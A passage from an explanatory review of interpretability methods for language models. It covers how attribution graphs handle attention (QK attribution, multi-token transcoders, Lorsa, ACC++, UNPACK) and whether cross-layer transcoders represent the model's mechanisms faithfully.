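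With the attention pattern frozen, a graph of this head would show one line break promoting another. It would omit the rhyme, which affects only where the head attends. Luger and colleagues found the same division in a head that helps Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. In their examples, which also included a dialogue and a sentiment-classification function, the head always copied content from the position it attended to, and the match between query and key selected the relevant content. But they examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced that the head has a single role.

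The banana experiment is good evidence that comparison can also depend on attention, since changing what the heads matched changed the answer. Luger and colleagues found a different kind of comparison in a head that responds to places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other city when it reached the country's name. The head's behaviour on ordinary text was less clear, so finding the odd one out may be only part of what it does.

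Attribution graphs provide less evidence about binding, which means keeping track of which things belong together. To answer "Anna has the key and Ben has the map. Who has the map?", a model has to connect "map" with "Ben" and not with "Anna". An obvious way is to attend from the question to "map", or to a tag that "map" shares with "Ben". Other researchers have studied the attention circuits behind binding with intervention experiments, but Kamath and colleagues list both binding and state tracking, such as following an object as it moves between boxes, as things they still want to examine with their method. Frozen graphs therefore seem likely to miss the main step in these tasks, but this isn't established.

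Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is central on a wide variety of prompts, but nobody has measured how many. Lindsey and colleagues report possible evidence against this. In many of their pruned graphs, the last token has features in every layer, while earlier tokens have features only in the early layers. They take this to mean that the model often fetches information from earlier tokens at an early stage and does most of the remaining computation at the last token. If so, the graph could still explain most of what happens after the information is fetched.

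But freezing attention could produce part of this shape. Suppose a middle-layer feature on an earlier token serves only to make a later head attend to that token. The graph has no edge for that role, so pruning removes the feature, and the earlier token seems inactive after the first few layers. The "correct answer" features in the multiple-choice question probably have this kind of role. The shape of the pruned graphs is therefore weak evidence that attention's role ends in the early layers.

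### What the choice of examples implies

Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention by saying that they focused on prompts where attention isn't responsible for the interesting part of the computation. They also report many other prompts where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools.

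Holding attention patterns fixed is defensible in the individual case studies. A graph can help explain how the model gets from "Texas" to "Austin" once the relevant information has arrived, without explaining every attention pattern. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as evidence that certain mechanisms exist, and one good example is enough to show that.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether attention is important. A graph made with frozen attention shows only the steps that remain, and these can seem convincing on their own. Some published examples turned out to depend on attention more than their diagrams showed. In the graph for a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), features for "small" led to features for "large", but the graph didn't explain how the meaning was reversed. The researchers suspected that special attention heads reversed it, but they couldn't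 confirm this with frozen attention or explain why such heads would be active on that prompt.

The selection also means that we can't infer from the published cases how language models usually work. Prompts with a visible chain of concepts were more likely to produce a satisfying graph than prompts that mainly involve finding or comparing things in the text. If we treated the published cases as typical, we would probably underestimate how much of the computation lies in choosing where to attend. We can't use the success rate of one quarter to correct for this, because the failures had several causes, including reconstruction errors, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many were due to attention.

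## Can attention be added to the graph?

Kamath and colleagues added two kinds of information to attribution graphs: which features made each attention head attend where it did (QK attribution), and how much of each edge each head carried (head loadings). Someone who sees a strong edge from "Sally" to the answer can then look up which heads carried it and which features made them attend to "Sally".

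### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head's score for two positions is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If we can write the stream at each position as a sum of features, we can multiply out the product. Kamath and colleagues get these sums from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream at every layer. For the query position $q$ and the key position $k$,

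$$x_q = \sum_i a_i\, v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j\, v_j + b + e_k.$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the feature activations at the two positions, $v$ stands for the features' decoder vectors, $b$ is the SAE's bias and $e$ is its reconstruction error. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the score becomes

$$x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a'_j\, \big(v_i^T\, W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

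The terms add up exactly to the attention score. The last step is to sort them by size and read the largest ones. Each pairs something at the query position with something at the key position.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for names of aunts and uncles has activation 2 at the second "Aunt" and 3 at "Sally". If the bracket for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the query-side bias paired with a key-side feature for first names adds 1, and the terms with errors subtract 0.5, the total score is 3.5. Most of it comes from the aunt-and-uncle feature being active at both positions. The bias term makes the head somewhat more likely to attend to first names, whatever is at the current position.

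As with the local replacement model, an exact sum is no evidence that the features are good, because the error terms fill any gap.

### Following an edge through one layer of heads

The number of routes between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid searching these routes by putting nodes at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one attention head in sequence.

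They tried three ways of adding attention to the graph. The first replaced each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, a sparse network whose features move between positions. The second kept the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the MLPs and added SAEs on the output of each attention layer. The third, which they chose, dropped the transcoders and used only residual-stream SAEs. With the first two, errors built up in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. A residual-stream SAE describes the whole stream afresh at each layer, so errors from earlier layers don't carry over.

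An edge between features in adjacent layers then has three parts: one through attention, one through the MLP and one that simply stays in the stream. The attention part is a sum over the heads of that layer, and the loading of head $h$ is its term in the sum:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s}.$$

The source feature $s$ is at position $p_s$, the target feature $t$ is at position $p_t$, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the attention weight from $p_t$ to $p_s$. This formula uses the target's decoder vector instead of the encoder vector used for edge weights in a transcoder graph, because Kamath and colleagues treat the SAE's encoder only as a way to find which features are active.

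If the source has activation 4 and the target has activation 2, a head with a bracket of 0.3 and an attention weight of 0.5 has a loading of 4 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.2. If a second head has a loading of −0.96, the total is only 0.24, but the separate loadings show that the two heads mostly cancel out.

### What the method recovered

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions suggest that they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads supply the information that Sally is an aunt by attending from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from a query-side feature for first names and a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several people with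 titles.

To test whether the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" steer attention, Kamath and colleagues scaled them only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. When they removed the features there, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features steer attention, but they had to intervene on about 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect. They suspect self-repair, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Consistent with this, they needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

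A variant of the prompt shows that one head can use several matches at once. If the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the end of the text matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-and-uncle features also match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle feature, contribute little to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues call this account a dramatic oversimplification, because they saw several other kinds of pair adding to the score.

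For the French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the open question was whether special heads turn "small" into "large" and, if so, what triggers them. The loadings show that a limited group of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Query-side features for the idea of an opposite and key-side features for adjectives help direct these heads. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to output "large" and began to output "petit" itself or words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

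In the multiple-choice question about World War II, a fairly small set of heads picks the answer. These heads always tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, because the query-side bias interacts with those features, and the tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B, either alone or while adding them to A or C, and report that the results support the mechanism.

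Kamath and colleagues could not, however, work out how the model decides that 1945 is correct, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question's mention of the end of the war. The new graph does rule out the possibility that the model always picks the middle option, since the choice follows the "correct answer" features.

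### Heads that check whether a statement is right

Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to answer whether a banana is yellow by first working out the banana's colour and then comparing it with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, the two groups of heads behind the edges from "banana" make the comparison. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads do so when it doesn't.

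QK attribution shows how the heads distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. The pair "red" and "banana" has the opposite effect.

On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is a strong test because it changes only what drives the attention and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was.

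Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, so more checks have to pass for a "Yes", while one clear mismatch may be enough for a "No". A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 just because the answer is far too large.

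The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", a feature at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with the feature for "5", which raises the concordance heads' score. If the question has 6 instead of 5, the discordance heads attend more. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. However, the evidence for sums comes from attention patterns and attributions, not from interventions like those on the banana prompt.

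The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide another check that doesn't depend on the SAE features. They tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a query and a key along the same direction raise the score, as expected for a head that detects agreement.

### What the extended graph still leaves out

Switching to residual-stream SAEs makes attention somewhat clearer but the MLP steps harder to interpret. Without transcoders, an edge can pass through the MLP's own neurons, so Kamath and colleagues have to use gradients, which describe only small changes around the current activations. If a neuron is off, its gradient is zero even if a somewhat larger input would turn it on. The resulting edges may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt.

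Another problem is that QK attribution explains scores, whereas the attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare. A pairing of a query-side feature with the key-side bias adds about the same amount to the score at every position, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Such a term could therefore rank first without affecting where the head attends, while a smaller term that applies only to "Sally" could determine where it attends.

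A model sometimes attends to one word partly because something lowered the attention score of another. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions at every position, including negative attributions, so their results contain this information. But they have no automatic way to pick out the important cases, so someone has to look through the lists.

Rotary position encodings, which many models use, add a further difficulty. They rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the same pair of features gives different attention scores at different distances. This effect doesn't come from anything in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues leave this complication out of their attention formulas, though they expect the idea to extend to all the common attention variants that they know of.

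### Replacing the attention layer with sparse features

Another approach treats attention as circuit tracing treats the MLPs, by training a sparse replacement for it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe several attempts at Anthropic, which they ask readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting and not like a finished paper. The most successful was the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features has an encoder that reads the stream at the source position, a decoder that writes at the destination, and a learned set of weights $c_{f,h}$ on the original heads' attention patterns. The activation that reaches position $i$ is

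$$z_{f,i} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_{f,j}.$$

A feature can combine patterns from several heads and subtract one from another. Jermyn and colleagues trained versions of the transcoder with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear attention patterns, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They take this as moderate evidence that the model spreads some attention features over several heads. If so, a list of head loadings would split one mechanism into pieces.

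Multi-token transcoders explain what moves from where to where, but they take the patterns $A^h$ from the original model, so they can't explain why a head attended to a word. The same is true of SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. Jermyn and colleagues found these SAEs only moderately useful in attribution graphs, because a reader could often have guessed the new features from the old graph.

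Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn attention patterns directly, with a method called QK diagonalization. It trains query and key features in matched pairs, so that each query feature interacts with only one key feature. This would avoid the long lists of pairs in QK attribution. But with few active features, they struggled to get the normalized error of the reconstructed patterns down to about 25%. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that simple matched pairs can't describe how attention patterns form.

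He, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replacing the heads, including their attention patterns, with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Lorsa consists of many small units, few of which are active at once. Each unit writes in a single direction, and groups of units share newly learned QK circuits. He, Wang and colleagues report that Lorsa recovers cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours such as induction.

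The OpenMOSS team combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced the public tool that draws these graphs for a small Qwen model. Attention units appear as triangular nodes. According to Neuronpedia, selecting one shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. These graphs come closest so far to including attention on the same terms as the MLPs.

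However, the attention layers add reconstruction errors of unreported size. Lorsa also learns new QK circuits, which explain why a Lorsa unit attends to a word, but the original heads may have attended there for other reasons. Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem because they don't explain attention patterns at all.

Luger and colleagues point out another drawback, which Lorsa shares with multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs. Each feature writes in one direction, so a head that can copy any word becomes many features, though it might be easier to understand as one behaviour.

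### Tracing attention in the original model

We can also leave the model as it is and ask which of its parts caused a head to attend somewhere. This is what ACC++ does, the method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. It starts from one head attending from a token $d$ to a token $s$. The head's QK matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, $u_k$ for the query side and $v_k$ for the key side, each with a strength $\sigma_k$:

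$$x_d^T\, W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

Because the stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, each combination of a component and a direction is a possible cause of the attention. Franco and colleagues call each combination a signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the actual attention weight and remove them, starting with the largest effect, until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph. They then repeat the procedure for the attention of the earlier heads.

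The ranking uses integrated gradients, which average the slope of the softmax along a path from no signal to the full signal. This corrects the error in the earlier two-token example, where the linear approximation failed because the slope was nearly flat. Removing a score of 6 in that example lowered the weight by 0.50, which matches the average slope along the path, about 0.083, multiplied by 6. ACC++ also works with rotary encodings, because it rotates the token vectors first and can then use one QK matrix per head.

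Franco and colleagues compared ACC++ with an earlier version that used a linear approximation to attention. On sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. The smaller graphs still accounted for the traced attention under the removal test. Removing the signals often changed performance on the task as well, even though it changed the stream only slightly. GPT-2's graphs changed mostly with the order of the names, and Pythia's changed with details of the wording.

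ACC++ has no reconstruction error because it doesn't reconstruct anything, but its signals are harder to read than SAE features. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model tested whether the description fit the texts where the signal was strongest better than it fit random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to separate signal from noise and doesn't fully measure how good a description is. The graph also doesn't show what an MLP computed, because its nodes are whole heads and MLPs.

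Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) present a related method, UNPACK, in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They treat both heads and MLPs as components that select from a set of stored values. A head selects among tokens, and an MLP among its neurons. UNPACK starts with the answer's logit and passes credit backwards. At each head, it divides the credit equally between the query, key and value, then divides each share among the earlier components that contributed to it.

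Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by removing components' contributions to later attention layers or MLPs and measuring the damage to predictions. Within a layer, the rank correlation between UNPACK's scores and this damage was 0.72–0.96. They also compared its paths with a well-known circuit that other researchers had found by intervention in GPT-2 small, for the task with two names. For each of three connections in that circuit, the expected heads appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of 3 or better. The method also distinguished query inputs from key inputs. The heads that suppress the repeated name ranked first among the inputs to the queries of the heads that copy the answer, but tenth among the inputs to their keys.

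These results are encouraging, but researchers already understood the task. UNPACK identifies the components that contributed to the answer, which may differ from those that were necessary for it. First-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control prompts without a repeated name, where credit for the circuit's heads fell sharply. Chen and colleagues could distinguish the first-layer components from the circuit's heads only because they had matching control prompts, which many tasks lack. The equal split between query, key and value is also an assumption, so we can't use UNPACK to determine whether a head mattered more for where it attended or for what it copied.

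| Method | Does it explain where heads attend? | Error from replacement | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues) | Scores, through pairs of features | SAE error at each layer | Competition between tokens, MLP steps |
| Multi-token transcoders (Jermyn and colleagues) | No | Attention layers | The original patterns |
| Lorsa with transcoders (Neuronpedia) | Yes, for Lorsa's own patterns | Attention layers and MLPs | Whether the original heads work the same way |
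| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | Yes, including competition | None | Unreadable signals, inside of MLPs |
| UNPACK (Chen and colleagues) | Partly, through components | None | Contribution may differ from causal effect |

Two other lines of work try to make attention easier to break into parts. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small groups of directions in which matching query and key features produce high scores. Draye and colleagues retrain the model so that it attends to fewer tokens. In their sparse GPT-2, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary one. However, the graph then describes the retrained model, which may not reach its answers in the same way as the original.

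### One head on many prompts

An attribution graph shows what an attention head does on one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the labels they give heads to hold in every context. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying a head across ordinary text. It shows where the head attends in many examples and uses a dictionary of 10 million features to compute QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

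One early head in Haiku does three unrelated things. It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split. In years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and three more digits, it attends from the last three digits to the "1". A graph from a prompt about line breaks would not show the other two behaviors.

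The attributions for years looked simple, with a feature for the three digits matching a feature for the "1". But when Luger and colleagues checked each year, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown that limit. An accurate explanation of one example can therefore suggest a rule that fails on other examples.

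The head that picks out a city from the wrong country posed the opposite problem, because its behaviour on ordinary text made little sense at first. In one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated sentence. QK attribution showed that "a" carried a feature for Zambia. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and another head had copied information about the country onto "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the head responded to the mismatch, though usually less strongly than in the original sentence.

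## Can a replacement match the activations and still compute differently?

An attribution graph can also be wrong about the steps it does include, because its features belong to the transcoder and not to the original model. A transcoder can produce the same MLP outputs as the model by a different method, much as two programs can sort a list through different steps.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, traces this risk to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with readable features and low error may be awkward to work with, but it won't misrepresent what a vector contains. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can have readable features and low error while using the wrong mechanism. Its outputs may differ from the original's only on unusual inputs.

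A transcoder has to reproduce the output of every MLP and not just the model's final answer, which gives some protection against this. Olah compares the constraint to making two sorting programs agree on the contents of memory after every step, which would probably force them to be the same program. Ameisen and colleagues rely on the same constraint and on a broad range of training text, but say that neither guarantees mechanistic faithfulness. Two toy networks whose true mechanism is known show how the protection can fail.

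### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

Olah's network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For each number, one neuron handles positive values and another negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution, with one feature for each neuron.

Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which fires on $p$ and writes $p$:

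$$\text{contribution} = p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has activation 1 and correctly writes a 1 in each of the first three places. On the input $(0.9, 0, 0, \ldots)$, the product is only 0.9, so the feature is inactive. With this feature, the transcoder has memorised $p$. Nothing in the original network corresponds to the feature, because the network processes the first three entries of $p$ separately.

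The transcoder memorises an input $p$ only if $p$ recurs in its training data and the training rewards sparsity. The true mechanism uses three active features on $p$ and the memorised one uses only one, so memorising $p$ means two fewer active features each time it appears. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorised features formed.

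Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and legal notices. Language models memorise some of these, and transcoders can too, so a transcoder feature for a repeated passage may be faithful to the model or may be an artefact of the transcoder's training. Reconstruction error is low in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

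Small changes to the input do reveal the difference. If the first number in $p$ rises slightly, the original network raises the first output by the same amount and leaves the others alone. The memorised feature raises the first three outputs together. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses. For the first three numbers near $p$, with the invented values from above and only the memorised feature active, the two Jacobians are

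$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah therefore added the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. Computing full Jacobians would be extremely expensive for a large MLP, but a random vector $v$ gives a cheap estimate. If its entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

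$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\, \|J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v\|^2 .$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between entries, which is 6 in the example. With this term in the loss, the memorised feature disappeared. The features for the first three numbers still pointed slightly away from their true directions.

A transcoder could artificially improve its score on this test by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but they change the slopes. The tanh penalty discourages this.

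Researchers probably shouldn't try to match a real model's Jacobian perfectly, because of superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian has one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. A good transcoder would ignore the weak ones. Olah calls his note very preliminary and advises low confidence in all its claims.

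Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared Jacobians in a real language model, Gemma 3 4B. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP and its transcoder, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of the agreement came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The other features on their own reached only about 0.05, although many are readable and detect things that no single neuron does, such as particular two-word phrases. Olah's argument implies that even an ideal transcoder would score below 1, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is a fault in the transcoder. The comparison also covers only the effects of very small changes to the input.

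Larger transcoders may make the problem worse. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that in the 18-layer model, the match between Jacobians seemed to deteriorate as transcoders grew. Training a larger transcoder to shrink the error nodes may therefore produce a graph that is more complete but further from the model's mechanism.

They give addition as an example of a changed mechanism. Transcoders split it into a lookup table, with a separate feature for facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. A transcoder feature can't do this, because it always writes the same vector. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose to replace the features with small matrices that switch on only under certain conditions:

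$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x .$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether matrix $t$ is active. When it is, $U_t V_t$ transforms the input instead of adding a fixed vector. These mixtures matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did at the same L0. But this work is also preliminary, and it's often harder to say what a matrix does than what a feature represents.

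### Two steps turned into one

A CLT's early features can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs, so having to match every layer restricts a CLT less than a PLT. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed for ICML 2026, uses a small hand-built network to show how this lets a CLT skip a step in the network's computation.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Layer 0 has four neurons:

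$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which combines their results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, neuron $e$ computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which shows that $a$ and $b$ differ. Neuron $h$ also computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, which shows that $c$ and $d$ differ. The other two get −3 before the ReLU and give 0. The final neuron computes $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the answer is true. If we change $c$ to 1, then $c$ and $d$ are equal, $h$ falls to 0, and the final neuron gives $1 - 1 = 0$.

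The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in layer 1. Four of its layer-0 features each fire on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, so only one of these fires on the example input. One of that feature's decoders writes the values of $e$ and $h$, and the other writes the final answer $i$. Four other features cover the cases where one of the XORs is false.

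An attribution graph based on this CLT would have arrows from the inputs straight to the final answer. It would have no errors, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1. But it would wrongly predict the effect of setting $e$ to 0. The original network's final neuron drops from 1 to 0, while the CLT's final answer stays at 1 because nothing in the CLT reads $e$. The PLT trained on the same network predicted this correctly. Its layer-1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and they fired only when the answer was true.

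### Why extra decoders cost so little

The CLT could have used the true mechanism, since it has features in both layers. But the sparsity penalty, $\tanh(c\, \|W_{\text{dec}}\|\, a)$ for each feature, is lower for the shortcut because $\|W_{\text{dec}}\|$ is the length of all the feature's decoders joined into one vector. If a feature has $N$ decoders of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while the separate lengths add up to $N$.

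Suppose $c \cdot a = 1$. A feature that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it writes to nine layers, the penalty is $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$, so the eight extra decoders add only about 0.23. Nine separate features, one in each layer, would have a total penalty of $9 \times 0.76 \approx 6.9$. TopK training has no such term, so it doesn't penalize the extra decoders at all.

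Replacing several steps with one usually requires more features. With two XOR pairs joined by AND, the answer is true for four inputs, so four lookup features are enough. With ten pairs, it would be true for $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inputs and need as many lookup features, whereas a two-step network would need only 21 neurons. The size of the dictionary discourages such a long lookup table, though the sparsity penalty doesn't, since only one or a few of the table's features are active at a time. The researchers accept that such tables may be infeasible for most of what a language model computes, in which case a CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps. They might still be feasible for common phrases and frequently repeated text.

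### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs shift computation into early features, these features should be active more often than later ones. To test this, the researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the numbers were similar across layers, even though the researchers trained all layers together, as with the CLT.

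This pattern is consistent with skipped steps, but a CLT working as intended would also produce it by merging chains of repeated features. The shift towards the first layer also doesn't seem to be universal. When Zhuo and colleagues had the layers of their Qwen CLT share one limit on active features, the middle layers got more than an equal share, even though TopK doesn't penalize extra decoders.

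The researchers also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, made with a published CLT and with published PLTs. They describe 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the caption of their plot, and don't explain the difference. The prompts were memorised passages, sentences written for the purpose and random sentences from the internet. For each graph they added up the positive edges and computed the share that comes from features in layers 0 to $n$:

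$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{k \in E_\ell} w_k},$$

where $E_\ell$ is the set of edges from features in layer $\ell$ and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$. With the PLTs, this share grew roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

Part of this contrast comes from how a CLT graph attributes effects to layers. An edge from a layer-0 feature includes everything that the feature writes at later layers, so the graph attributes work to layer 0 that the model's later MLPs may have done. The CLT and the PLTs also came from separate projects, so differences in training could have contributed.

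Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the weights of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of its output a feature wrote to later layers, the less its encoder resembled any neuron in the MLP at its own layer. The correlation ranged from −0.59 to −0.93 across layers. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections aren't faithful. But a faithful CLT feature might also not resemble any single neuron if the model computes that feature with neurons in several layers.

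### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The most detailed comparison concerns Gemma 2 2B's prediction of one word in the MIT licence, a short text attached to a great deal of software. The licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and the model predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. The question is whether it does so from memory alone.

According to the PLT graph, the prediction combines memory with general grammar. One group of late features promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". Another is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in the same form. Together they single out "sell". The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell", but its main inputs come from features in layers 0 and 1 that represent individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the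 present-tense features, and the graph looks like pure memorisation.

They then checked whether the present-tense features were specific to the licence. These features fired at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers suppressed the features on the licence, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". On a licence text they had made up, the same intervention shifted the prediction towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

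These results support the PLT account, since the features affect the form of the verb on text that the model can't have memorised. A CLT that merges this step into memorised licence features would misrepresent how the model handles a new licence. Olah's toy model is another reason to be cautious about the CLT's account, because a widely copied text is the kind of text that a transcoder under sparsity pressure would memorise on its own.

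The researchers don't claim to have settled the matter, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma or GPT-2 to check these comparisons against. The model may use a lookup table for the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLTs would have added a step that the model doesn't need. The researchers also report that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. They can't explain this, since memorised sequences should be the easiest to represent with a lookup table. The CLT graph for the licence may therefore be poor for some other reason.

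### Does a skipped step matter if the answer is right?

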